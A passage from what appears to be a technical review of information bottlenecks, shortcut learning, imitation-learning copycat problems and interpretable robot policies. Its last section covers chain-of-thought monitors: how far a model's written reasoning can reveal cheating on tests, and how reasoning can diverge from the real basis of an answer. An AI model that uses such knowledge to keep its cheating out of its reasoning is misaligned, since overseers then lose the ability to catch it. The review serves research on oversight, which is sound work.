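Further tests on Hopper examined what the code contained by using a new network to predict the last action from the code and the next action. Its error, in thousandths, was 0.38 for the plain imitator and 5.97 after targeted removal, compared with 5.00 for a network that received only the next action. So targeted removal left almost no information about the last action beyond what the next action revealed. The study doesn't report the same test for the bottleneck alone, so it's unclear whether the bottleneck helped by removing this information or something else.

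Targeted removal also raised the error in predicting the expert's next action on new recordings from 0.00089 to 0.00948, even though the resulting policy earned more than twice as much reward. Choosing between the two policies by their accuracy on recordings would therefore have favored the one that earned less reward.

### Withholding history, and two later remedies

Designers can also prevent a controller from copying its last action by withholding earlier images, much as the researchers deleted the opponent from Pong. Whether this works depends on what other information the history contains.

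The keyframe study tested this in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, on routes with dense traffic. The policies received either the current image alone or the current image and six earlier ones. In one version they also received the car's speed. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the version without speed and added a new method. The table shows how many of 100 drives succeeded.

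| Method | Speed given, 2021 | Speed withheld, 2021 | Speed withheld, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 | 9.2 | 13.1 |
| Image history | 33.0 | 25.7 | 34.1 |
| Adversary method from 2020 | 35.7 | 27.4 | 31.2 |
| Keyframe method | 43.4 | 36.8 | 41.9 |
| Residual prediction | Not tested | Not tested | 52.0 |

Withholding history worked as well as the keyframe method when the policy received the speed, but it was the worst choice when the policy didn't, because the policy couldn't tell how fast it was going. Supplying the speed can also create a shortcut. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes driving policies that learn, from the speed reading, that a stopped car stays stopped.

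The adversary method brought little or no improvement when the inputs were images. Wen and colleagues had already found this in 2020, and Chuang and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of adversarial training on large, complex inputs.

The keyframe method changes how much each recorded step counts in training, without changing the policy's inputs. It first trains a small network to predict the expert's actions from past actions only. Where this network makes large errors, the expert has probably reacted to something new, so those steps get more weight. If the expert's action changes in 1% of steps and each of those steps counts ten times as much, the weighted error of a policy that always repeats the last action rises from 1% to about 9%. Wen and colleagues warn that too much weight on these steps can make the car fail to keep its lane.

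Residual prediction splits the network in two. A memory network takes the image history and learns to predict the change in action, a(t) − a(t−1). The main policy receives only the current image and the memory network's internal features. Because the memory network's target subtracts out the last action, retaining that action is less useful for its prediction. The policy's training errors also can't alter the memory network, so they can't train it to pass the last action along.

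The division itself may explain much of the improvement. When Chuang and colleagues trained the memory network to predict the last action, which should have been the worst possible target, the policy still completed 47 drives, compared with 52 for the full method and 34 for an ordinary policy with image history. However, results varied between runs.

They also tested directly whether the policies relied on apparent motion. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, then replaced all the earlier images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be standing still. Nothing in the scene required a stop, but the ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases, the keyframe policy in 23.0% and the residual policy in 16.2%. A real camera could record a still sequence, unlike a blurred image, so this is good evidence that the later methods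 reduced the reliance on past motion without eliminating it.

### Choosing which moments to remember

According to *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026), most of the best robot policies still use only the current observation. This avoids one source of copying, but the robot can't remember which drawers it has already searched.

They found that history does less harm when a policy has to predict a long run of actions at once. In a task where the robot enters a password on a grid of buttons, they tested how accurately a policy's internal features revealed the number of buttons pressed so far. The error was 7.2 times as high on the robot's own attempts as on expert recordings for policies that predicted 10 actions, and 2.9 times as high for those that predicted 50. A likely reason is that repeating the last action is a poor way to predict the next 50.

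The researchers also trained the policy's encoder to report the number of buttons pressed, which is what the task requires it to remember. The reports became more accurate on new expert recordings, but the robot's success rate fell from 56% to 19%. The recordings contained too few of the mistakes and corrections that occur when the robot acts for itself, so accurate reports on them did not ensure that the encoder would count reliably in those conditions.

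BPP limits the history the policy sees to a few images of events that people have specified, such as a button press or the opening of a drawer. A separate vision-language model, which answers questions about images, finds these events. As a result, two attempts that differ only in how often the robot fumbled look alike to the policy. On four real tasks, BPP's success rates were 70% higher than those of the best alternative. An overseer can look at the selected images, but they may still contain shortcuts, and a person has to know in advance which events matter.

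*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* reports that remedies for one kind of confusion haven't been shown to work on another. The general alternative is to let the policy act and ask an expert what it should have done in each situation. With 1,000 such answers, the Walker2d imitator in the 2020 study scored 2,170, compared with the expert's 2,428, but the method requires an expert to be available throughout training.

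### A budget of 48 tokens

Designers limit visual input as well as history. Robot policies typically divide each camera image into patches and represent each patch by a token, a list of numbers. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of limiting the information these tokens pass on. Their policy for robot arms, CoRP, has 48.9 million parameters, which is small for such a system.

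One approach, CoRP, limits the number of tokens by combining 256 patch tokens per camera into 48. A learned query produces each of the 48 as a weighted blend of all the patches. The written instruction adjusts the queries, so the tokens for "open the drawer" and "put the bowl on the plate" can draw on different parts of the same image.

The other limit is a variational bottleneck on each token. Its penalty is the same whatever the instruction is.

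The researchers tested all four combinations on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks. Ten of these tasks, called LIBERO-Goal, share the same scene, so the robot can identify the task only from the instruction.

| Visual input | Success, all tasks | Success, LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 tokens | 83.2% | 55.8% |
| All 256 tokens, variational bottleneck | 77.8% | 33.6% |
| 48 tokens | 97.0% | 95.8% |
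| 48 tokens, variational bottleneck | 75.9% | 33.0% |

LIBERO-Goal accounts for 10 of the 13.8 points that the token budget added to the average. To find out why, Chen and colleagues kept the images fixed, swapped the instruction for one from another task, and measured how much the visual tokens changed. The relative change was 49.7% with 48 tokens, 5.4% with all 256, and 13.6% with 48 tokens plus the variational bottleneck. They conclude that the budget helps by selecting details that suit the instruction, and that the variational bottleneck suppresses this selection.

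The swap shows that the visual tokens depend on the instruction, but not which visual details they contain. A token could change because it now encodes the drawer instead of the bowl, or because the instruction altered its values without changing what it encodes from the image. Distinguishing these would require changing the drawer and the bowl separately in the picture and observing how the robot moves.

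It's also doubtful that the lower token count itself caused the improvement. The version with 48 tokens has an extra layer that blends patches according to the instruction, whereas the version with 256 adjusts each patch separately. The 48-token limit is also loose, because each token contains 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the tokens could hold about 590,000 bits per camera, roughly half as much as the image itself. Every patch can contribute to every token, so the limit doesn't give an overseer a list of discarded patches.

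The result for the variational bottleneck comes from one penalty strength and one training seed, and a weaker penalty might have preserved more of the useful detail. So the experiment shows that a penalty on bits can remove information a robot needs, but not that every variational bottleneck will.

Removing the instruction altogether cut success on LIBERO-Goal from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what a robot would achieve by picking one of the ten goals at random. On RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots where the scene shows what to do, removing the instruction raised success by about 2.7 points. Training on such scenes does little to teach a policy to use its instructions, so a high score is weak evidence that it will follow a new one.

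### A gate on each patch

*See Less, Specify More* (Wu, Matsushima and Ota, 2026) tested robot policies on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the original LIBERO tasks. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 97.1% of the original tasks, but its success rate averaged about 6% when objects were moved to new positions and under 1% when the task itself changed. CoRP, which succeeds in 97.0% of the original tasks, could therefore have a similar weakness.

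Their own method, S2, keeps the patches separate. A small network called a gate takes each patch token and the instruction as input, and multiplies the token by a number between 0 and 1. Training penalises the squared difference between the average of these numbers and a chosen budget. The gate learns from the robot's actions which patches to keep, so nobody has to mark the important regions.

Compared with π0.5, a strong existing policy, S2 raised average success on LIBERO-PRO from about 27% to 46% when objects moved, and from about 25% to 41% when the task changed. On eight real-robot tasks, it raised success from 54.2% to 79.0%. But S2 also gives the robot more detailed instructions, so we can't tell from these figures how much the gate alone contributes.

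The gate produces a map that an overseer can look at. *AIRoA-0* (2026), which describes a later robot model with the same kind of gate, shows such maps for 25 steps of various tasks. But a gate could meet a budget of 0.3 without favouring any patch, by multiplying every token by 0.3. The gate also has a minimum value that keeps a trace of every token, so a dark patch on the map may still affect the robot's movements, as with the soft masks in TaskSense.

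### Steering through a bottleneck code

A narrow code may also be a convenient place to correct a policy. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, first train a robot by imitation and put a variational bottleneck between the part that reads the cameras and the part that generates movements. In most experiments the code has 8, 16 or 32 numbers. They then freeze the policy and use reinforcement learning to train a small network that nudges the code:

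new code = z + λΔz,

where Δz is the nudge and λ sets its size. The frozen policy turns the new code into a sequence of movements.

Nudging the code raised average success by 33.7 percentage points on four real-world tasks, including flipping a model egg and putting banknotes into a wallet, though each task had only one training run with this method. On a simulated task called Square, it succeeded in 98.7% of trials, compared with 90.7% for a method that corrects the movements directly, and the robot also moved more smoothly.

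Further tests on Square show which features of the code matter:

- Nudging the uncompressed features instead of the code worked worse and was less stable.
- Codes of 8 to 32 numbers led to final success rates of 98–99%, compared with 68% for 4 numbers and 91% for 128.
- Nudges with λ = 0.2 led to 98% success, but with λ = 0.5 the rate was 74%, probably because the new codes were too unlike those the policy had learned to use.

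Changing the weight of the information penalty a hundredfold made no clear difference. On two other tasks, a bottleneck without noise or a penalty also worked. The benefit for steering therefore seems to come from a small code that suits the task rather than from a low bit count.

These interventions show that changing the code changes what the robot does, but not that a person could read the code or choose the right change, because the nudging network found its corrections by trial and error. An earlier method, SOE, let people select which numbers in the code to vary. Yu and colleagues also say that nudging can't produce a skill the frozen policy lacks, and that the bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the robot ignores irrelevant changes. When they replaced the model egg with a real one, which is softer, the robot succeeded in five of ten attempts.

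Steering can also undo the limit on what the policy uses. The nudging network receives the uncompressed camera features as well as the code, so the nudge can reintroduce information that the bottleneck removed. An overseer who had worked out which inputs affected the original code would have to do so again for the corrected robot.

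## Coloured digits: when compression removes a shortcut and when it selects one

The opponent's paddle in Pong and the last action in imitation learning were shortcuts that came with the task. Researchers can also plant a shortcut, which lets them control how well it predicts the right answer. They often do this by colouring pictures of handwritten digits so that the colour predicts the label in training but not in the test.

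*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced the best-known version, in which a network has to tell whether a digit is below 5. A random quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that uses only the digit's shape is right about 75% of the time. The colour agrees with the label in 80% of one set of training images and 90% of another, but in only 10% of the test images. A network that uses only the colour scores about 85% in training and 10% in the test.

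Encoding the relevant fact about the digit's shape takes one bit, and so does encoding its colour, which is red or green. In the training images, the colour provides 0.39 bits of information about the label, and the shape 0.19. If a bottleneck can carry only one of them, keeping the colour therefore scores better on the objective, however heavily each bit is penalised. In other versions of the task, however, compression removes the colour shortcut.

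### What the penalty counts

The penalty depends on how many bits a code carries, not on how much work it takes to compute them. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) shows that a smooth, reversible change to a code leaves its mutual information with the input unchanged. The same is true of reversible changes to the input. A bit that an encoder copies from one pixel is therefore penalised as much as a bit that takes a thousand steps to compute.

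The position of the bottleneck can still increase the penalty for using a difficult rule. Suppose an agent observes two fair bits and should turn left if they match and right if they differ (their exclusive-or). A third bit, the shortcut, agrees with the correct action 95% of the time. The agent receives a reward of 1 for the correct action and loses λ for each bit that crosses the bottleneck.

If the encoder can only pass on its inputs unchanged, the true rule requires both bits and scores 1 − 2λ. The shortcut scores 0.95 − λ, and an agent that ignores all three bits scores 0.5, so the shortcut is the best of the three when λ is between 0.05 and 0.45. If the encoder computes the exclusive-or first, it only has to pass on the result. The true rule then scores 1 − λ and beats the shortcut for every value of λ.

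| Price per bit, λ | True rule, both bits sent | Shortcut | True rule, exclusive-or computed first | No information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

(The table covers only deterministic rules. An agent that could also send noisy bits might switch at different prices.)

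Hard attention is closer to the first case, because it selects parts of the input without combining them. A variational bottleneck behind a deep encoder is closer to the second. An overseer can read the first more easily, since the bits that pass through show which inputs the agent used. In the second, the overseer sees a single bit, which doesn't show which inputs the encoder used to compute it.

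A designer could also count only the information that a particular kind of network can use, as *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* (2020) does. The amount then depends on which network is chosen. A code could contain almost no information that a network with two hidden units can use, but still enough for a network with 128 units to predict the label.

### When the shortcut is redundant

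Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, worked out when compression should remove a shortcut. They consider training data from several environments, or sets of examples collected under different conditions. A stable feature has the same relationship to the label in every environment, while a shortcut's relationship varies.

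A stable feature is fully informative if the rest of the input reveals nothing more about the label. Ahuja and colleagues think this is true of most photographs labelled by people, because the person looked at the object and not the background. A stable feature is partly informative if the shortcut adds information about the label. In the original coloured digits, the shape is partly informative. The colour depends on the final label, including its errors, so it reveals something about those errors that the shape can't.

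In the simplest example, the label equals a stable bit, and a shortcut bit usually agrees with it. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of the two bits with a threshold. If the stable bit has a weight of 1, the shortcut has a weight of 0.5 and the threshold is 0.75, the classifier makes no mistakes in training. But if the shortcut later takes the value 3, as if a colour had become much stronger, it contributes 1.5 to the sum, and the classifier outputs 1 even when the stable bit is 0.

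This classifier, which keeps both the shortcut and the stable bit, is right in every training environment, so ordinary training and comparing environments can't rule it out. Compression rules it out because the smallest code that makes no mistakes contains only the stable bit. If the shortcut agrees with the stable bit 90% of the time, keeping both takes 1.47 bits, while the stable bit alone takes 1 bit and gives perfect accuracy. The shortcut alone also takes 1 bit but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.

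This depends on the training examples where the two bits disagree. If the bits always agreed, either would be sufficient and would take 1 bit, so compression would give no reason to choose the stable one.

Ahuja and colleagues also prove that a bottleneck can speed up learning in this example. Ordinary gradient descent eventually drops the shortcut too, but more slowly. For one strength of penalty, they calculate a time by which the shortcut's weight has fallen to 0.1% of the stable bit's weight. Without the penalty, it would still be at least 9% at that time.

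### When the shortcut adds information

In another of their examples, the label is the exclusive-or of two stable bits, except that it is sometimes wrong. The shortcut matches the label more often in training than the exclusive-or does, and it is smaller than the two bits, so a bottleneck selects it. Computing the exclusive-or before the bottleneck doesn't help, because the result would take as many bits as the shortcut and predict the label less well.

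Comparing environments can help identify the shortcut. The method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* looks for a code for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. In the two-class digit task, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, so no single probability estimate based on colour fits both. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both.

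Ahuja and colleagues combine the two ideas. Their method picks the predictor whose output has the lowest entropy among those that are accurate enough and pass this invariance test. They prove the following results for linear models.

| Stable features | Ordinary training | Bottleneck alone | Invariance alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative, classification | Fails | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
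| Partly informative, regression | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |

A method succeeds here if, in every new environment, it makes no more errors than the noise in the labels makes unavoidable. The first row assumes that every value the stable features take in new environments also appeared in training. Ahuja and colleagues prove that without this assumption, no deterministic method can guarantee success in such classification tasks. The second row requires more than twice as many training environments as the input has dimensions, so an agent with a ten-dimensional input would need at least 21.

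### The coloured-digit results

In their experiments, Ahuja and colleagues replaced entropy with the variance of the network's internal code, which is easier to compute and sets an upper limit on the entropy. They used the original two-class task and a ten-class version in which each digit has its own colour. In the ten-class version, the colour matches the digit in 100% of one training set and at least 90% of the other, and is random in the test set. The last column gives the accuracy of a network trained on images whose colour was unrelated to the label.

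| Test | Ordinary training | Bottleneck alone | Invariance alone | Both | No colour shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, partly informative shape | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% | 70.4% |
| Ten classes, fully informative shape | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 99.0% |
| Wildlife photographs from a new location | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% | Not reported |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% | Not reported |

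The pattern fits the theorems, but the bottleneck contributed less than it appears. In the ten-class task, it closed only about 30% of the gap between ordinary training and training without the shortcut. In the two-class task, the bottleneck alone scored 50.2%, about the same as guessing. If the penalty on information about the input is high enough, the best code carries no information at all. *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019) shows that this can happen even when the objective weights a bit about the label many times more heavily than a bit about the input.

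That is probably what happened here, because Ahuja and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty for this task using images from the test conditions. A model that follows the colour scores 10% in those conditions, so a penalty that erased everything would have looked like an improvement. When they chose the strength using only images like those in training, all four methods scored below 20%. In the ten-class task, however, they could find a good penalty using only images like those in training.

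Position mattered too. In both digit tasks, penalising the last hidden layer worked much better than penalising the output.

The combined method also failed in a case where the theory suggests it should work. On an artificial version of the task of telling cows from camels, where the background is the shortcut, it made no errors after training on three environments but got 43% wrong after training on six. The bottleneck alone got 2% wrong with six. The theorem describes the best solution, but training with a particular pair of penalties may not find it.

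Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, use a different test for unstable features. They train two predictors on the code Z and tell only one of them which environment D an image comes from. If knowing the environment helps, the code means different things in different places. The objective is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − λ I(Y;D|Z) − β I(X;Z),

where the middle term is the advantage of knowing the environment. On a version of the ten-class task, their method scored 69.5% with compression alone, 66.9% with invariance alone and 74.2% with both. The last figure had a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so the benefit of combining them is uncertain. Ordinary training scored only 11.2% in their study, compared with 60.3% in the study by Ahuja and colleagues, so their setups must have differed. Across seven datasets of real images, the full method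 beat the alternatives by less than one percentage point on average.

Later methods have come close to the limit on the two-class task. A method in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) scored 70.2%, compared with 71.0% for a network given only grey images.

### Shortcuts that pass both tests

A shortcut can satisfy the invariance test and also take fewer bits to encode than the stable feature. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives two examples in which the combined method then selects the shortcut.

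In one example, the stable feature is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and its sign determines the label. The shortcut is −1 or 1 in one training environment and −½ or ½ in the other, and its sign matches the label in both. Both features therefore predict the label perfectly in training, but the stable feature takes 2.6 bits to encode and the shortcut takes 1, so the combined method selects the shortcut. In a test environment where the shortcut's sign is reversed, the method gets every answer wrong.

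As in the exclusive-or example, the result depends on the processing before the bottleneck. The encoder here is linear, so it can't reduce the stable feature to its sign. An encoder that could would need only 1 bit for either feature, but compression still wouldn't favour the stable one.

In the other example, the shortcut has a single value throughout each training environment, but it reveals the label perfectly when the environments are pooled. The combined method measures entropy within each environment, where the shortcut carries no bits. A predictor based on the shortcut is wrong half the time in the test.

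Deng and Jia's remedy uses counterfactual supervision, which is information about what the right label would be if part of the input were different. With it, their method can work even with data from a single environment. Counterfactual supervision is like moving the coin or stopping the opponent in a game, but it is used during training rather than to test a finished agent. Someone has to supply this information because the original examples don't contain it.

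### Features that are easy to learn

The objective defines the best code, but gradient descent may reach a different one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how reliably a feature predicts the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a less reliable shortcut, then multiplied the shortcut by a constant to make it easier to extract.

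Networks relied too heavily on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and slight in linear models. Hermann and colleagues found a similar effect in images that contained a circle and a square, whose colours each predicted the label. An image-recognition network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was the less reliable predictor. This may help explain why networks often classify photographs by their backgrounds, which usually cover more of the picture than the object does.

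Multiplying a feature by 64 is reversible, so it makes no difference to the ideal bottleneck. A bottleneck therefore doesn't impose an extra penalty on the features that are easiest to learn by gradient descent.

Availability is partly tied to reliability, though. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability in a trained model and found that it rose as the shortcut agreed more often with the label. When a dataset has several shortcuts, the measure can miss one that the network learns later than another.

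*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proved that gradient descent can learn a shortcut instead of an exclusive-or. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The exclusive-or determines the label by whether the first two numbers match. The third number is the shortcut, which usually agrees with the label, and the rest are noise. The network has one hidden layer and no bottleneck.

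Of the first three numbers, only the third predicts the label by itself. Early in training, the network's responses to the shortcut and the exclusive-or both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a head start of roughly the square root of d. The network soon gives confident, correct answers whenever the shortcut is right. Those examples then provide little signal for further learning, and the response to the exclusive-or stays small.

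As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even with enough training data that the network would learn the exclusive-or if there were no shortcut. The proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks as d grows, that the starting weights are small, and that the batches are large.

A network can learn the true rule, the exclusive-or, if enough training examples are exceptions to the shortcut. In a simulation with 100 numbers per input, the shortcut dominated when 10% of examples were exceptions. With a larger share, some neurons began to learn the exclusive-or after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both the exceptions and the other examples correctly. In a simplified model of a single neuron, the response to the exclusive-or grows about four times as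 fast with 10% exceptions as with 1%.

The theorem complicates the earlier remedy of computing the exclusive-or before the bottleneck, because the encoder must first learn to compute it. Until then, the encoder may have to send two bits for the true rule but only one for the shortcut, so an early penalty on information could make the shortcut harder to unlearn. Lu and colleagues initially trained their agents without a penalty, for a different reason. The same schedule might help if the data contain enough exceptions to the shortcut, but LaBonte and Muthukumar didn't study an information penalty.

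There may also be no single best layer for the bottleneck. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) retrained image classifiers to find which layers caused their shortcuts. Earlier layers generally did more to encode the shortcut and later ones did more to lose the intended feature, but no single layer accounted for either effect. The paper concludes that remedies aimed at particular layers should depend on the network and the data.

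### Causal bottlenecks

A bottleneck can also keep a misleading feature because the feature and the target share a cause, called a confounder. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, use the example of mutations and body mass in mice. Wild mice tend to be lighter than laboratory mice and carry different mutations. A mutation common in wild mice will therefore predict low body mass even if it has no effect on body mass.

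Suppose half the mice are wild, and 80% of wild mice are light compared with 20% of laboratory mice. A harmless mutation occurs in 90% of wild mice and 10% of laboratory mice. Then 74% of mice with the mutation are light, compared with 26% of those without it. The mutation carries 0.17 bits about whether a mouse is light, and a standard bottleneck will keep it if the penalty on information is low enough. But adding the mutation to a mouse, or removing it, would not change whether that mouse is light.

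The causal bottleneck replaces the information that a code provides about the target with the information one gains by setting the code. In the notation used earlier, the objective is to maximise

I_c(Y | do(Z)) − β I(X;Z),

where "do" means that someone intervenes on Z instead of observing it. Nobody can set a code directly, so Simoes and colleagues define this as setting the input to one of the values that would produce that code. To estimate the effect without an experiment, they compare mice within each strain and then average over the strains:

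p(y | do(x)) = Σ_s p(s) p(y | x, s).

In the example, a mouse has a 50% chance of being light whether or not it is given the mutation, so the mutation carries zero causal information about whether the mouse is light, and the bottleneck drops the mutation.

Simoes and colleagues tested the method on three small artificial systems. In the hardest, two mutations each have a small effect on body mass and a much larger one together. A third partly protects against the combination, and a fourth has no effect but varies with the strain. When the researchers turned off the penalty on bits but allowed the code only four values, the method found the correct grouping in 95% of runs. The code distinguished mice with neither harmful mutation, with one, with both, and with both plus the protective mutation, and ignored the fourth mutation. The standard bottleneck failed to find the right grouping in the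 systems with a confounder.

The same reasoning applies to the two-class coloured digits. The colour is an effect of the label, so repainting a digit wouldn't change its label, and the colour carries no causal information. The previous action in imitation learning is similar, because the traffic light affects both it and the next action.

However, a feature that doesn't cause the target can still be good evidence about it. A causal bottleneck with "fire" as its target would discard a smoke alarm, because the alarm doesn't cause the fire, but a robot should still respond to the alarm. In one of the tests by Ahuja and colleagues, the stable features are effects of the label. The causal objective suits someone who wants to know what to change, but an agent that has to recognise a situation may need features that indicate it without causing it.

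The method also needs more than ordinary training data, because researchers must measure a suitable set of confounders, such as the strain, or know the effects of interventions in some other way. Tamim (2026), in *Causal Direction from Convergence Time*, combines a causal bottleneck with an objective for choosing actions and describes a circularity in which computing the causal information requires a causal graph, which shows what affects what, but learning an accurate graph requires a good code. Tamim proposes alternating between learning the graph and learning the code, and reports tests of the combined method on synthetic data.

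### Fewer bits as a warning sign

If a shortcut is simpler than the intended feature, a network that finds it may use less information without any penalty. In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) added a small white patch to the corner of every even digit and trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones. They estimated an upper limit on the information each network's code carried about the image.

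With the patch, this estimate rose and then fell sharply. From about the same point, the network got worse on images without patches, although its accuracy on the training images stayed high. A gradient map showed that it relied mainly on the patch. Adnan and colleagues varied the share of even digits with the patch from 50% to 100%, and the estimate settled at a lower value the more often the patch appeared. They found a similar pattern in photographs of faces, where hair colour was a shortcut for predicting whether the dataset labelled a person male or female.

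A low bit count can therefore be a sign of a shortcut, just as easily predicted actions were a sign of copying in the imitation-learned robots. But a network that has found a simple and correct rule would also use few bits, so a low count doesn't prove that there is a shortcut. In these experiments, the researchers could compare each network with one trained without the shortcut, which an overseer usually can't do. The estimates also apply to infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse than real ones.

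In experiments, bottlenecks often work best at intermediate strengths. *IronMan* (2026) tested a robot policy on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tasks whose conditions differ from those in training. Every bottleneck size and strength it compared beat the baseline success rate of 73.4%, and intermediate strengths did best. The paper suggests that a weak bottleneck lets irrelevant details through and a strong one removes information the robot needs. Success rates alone can't confirm this, because a robot could also do better by relying on a shortcut that still works in the new conditions.

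## Language agents: when the narrow channel is made of sentences

A robot's bottleneck code is hard to read, and a concept layer like the one in Pong requires people to choose its entries in advance. Sentences might avoid both problems, since an agent could describe whatever matters in words people already know, but they aren't necessarily a narrow channel. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token a language model writes can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 1,000-token passage can carry up to about 16,600. Ordinary prose carries far less, but limiting the length of a passage doesn't ensure that an agent writes ordinary prose.

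### Writing a rule, then acting under it

In *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024) trained agents that alternate between acting and writing rules. The agent first attempts the task. A language model then compares the agent's most and least successful attempts and writes a rule that separates them, such as "go south on red squares". The agent learns under this rule, and its new attempts provide the examples for the next one.

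For simple reinforcement learners, the language model turns the rule into action probabilities π_L(a|s). The agent also keeps a table of values Q(s,a), which estimate the future reward from taking action a in state s. When it updates this table, it assumes that its next action will be the one that maximises

Q(s,a) + λ log π_L(a|s),

where λ is the weight of the rule. This is the most probable action of a free-energy agent whose default policy is π_L and whose β is 1/λ. Suppose that λ is 0.25 and the rule gives one action a probability of 80% and another 5%. The agent then prefers the second action only if its value is at least 0.69 higher.

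The rule is therefore a default that experience can override, and information can affect the agent's actions without passing through the rule. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest value in its table. Someone who reads the rule learns what influenced the agent's training, but not everything that determines its behaviour.

### A game with 120 equally good conventions

In the coordination game SaySelect, a speaker sees which two of five balls are blue and sends numbers to a listener, who has to pick the blue balls. Any one-to-one matching of numbers to balls works, so there are 120 equally good conventions. All of them use the same number of bits, so a penalty on information couldn't favour the one people expect, in which 1 means ball 1, 2 means ball 2, and so on.

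Srivastava and colleagues measured how similar the listener's policy was to this convention, on a scale from 0 to 1. As a control, they corrupted the rules, for example by labelling successful attempts as failures. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Rules | Similarity after 500 episodes | Similarity after 6,000 | Reward after 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the best and worst attempts | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
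| Written from the best attempts only | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Corrupted | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

Agents without rules also learned to win, but their conventions were even less like the expected one than those of agents with corrupted rules. The content of the rules clearly mattered. The language model had learned from human writing which convention people find natural, and its rules steered the agents towards that convention. An observer who assumed it could probably predict nearly all of the listener's choices, so predictability improved here without any reduction in bits.

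The agents could also learn an unnatural convention. When the researchers gave the speaker a fixed, scrambled convention, the listener learned it faster than a listener told to pick the same number as its partner. In one example, the final rule for the scrambled convention listed five separate pairings, while the rule for the natural convention was a single sentence.

### Mazes, pictures and a heavy bag

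In a 7 × 7 maze, red squares marked where the best move was south, and blue squares marked where it was north and then east. All the final rules included the meaning of red, and 60% included the meaning of blue. Agents with rules then learned a new maze with the same colours faster than agents without rules. But when the language model chose every move from the final rule alone, it never reached the goal in time, because the rule left out much of what the agent needed to know, such as what to do on uncoloured squares.

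In another task, a robot arm had to lift a heavy paper bag. Without feedback from the task, a model suggested lifting it by the handles, which could tear. Rules based on the robot's own attempts directed it to places such as the bottom of the bag. With these rules, the robot earned more reward than an ordinary reinforcement learner, averaged over 20 runs.

Srivastava and colleagues also gave the results to people in three studies:

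- Fifty students solved a maze. Those who received a rule from a different maze with the same colours took fewer steps than those who received a picture of the best moves in that maze, or no help.
- Twenty online workers rebuilt pictures from written descriptions. They were faster and more accurate when the describing model had followed a learned rule, and 55% preferred those descriptions.
- Twelve online workers described photographs of birds for an image generator. The half who had learned rules produced better matches, with statistically significant gains for species and colour.

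These studies show that the rules can teach people a task, but they do not show that people who read a rule can predict the agent. A rule about colours could help a student even if the agent found its way by memorising positions. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a rule could create false trust where safety is at stake, and suggest that people verify the rules then.

### Can the answer get around the text?

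Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers often have a second model, called a monitor, read this text for signs of misbehaviour. The text is a bottleneck only if information must pass through it to reach the answer. Normally, information can also reach the answer directly through the network's internal calculations, because the answering model still has access to the question.

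Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out how much the text can help a monitor. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output and Y a property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. The best monitor that reads the reasoning can be more accurate than the best one that reads only the prompt by at most

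√(2 I(Y;Z|X)).

If the reasoning carries 0.02 nats of information about cheating, it can raise the monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

A model's written reasoning may reveal a lot about its output but nothing about whether it is cheating, because the information may all be about something else, such as the names of a program's variables. The reasoning may also match the output only because the model chose an answer first and then explained it. Ruling this out would require changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

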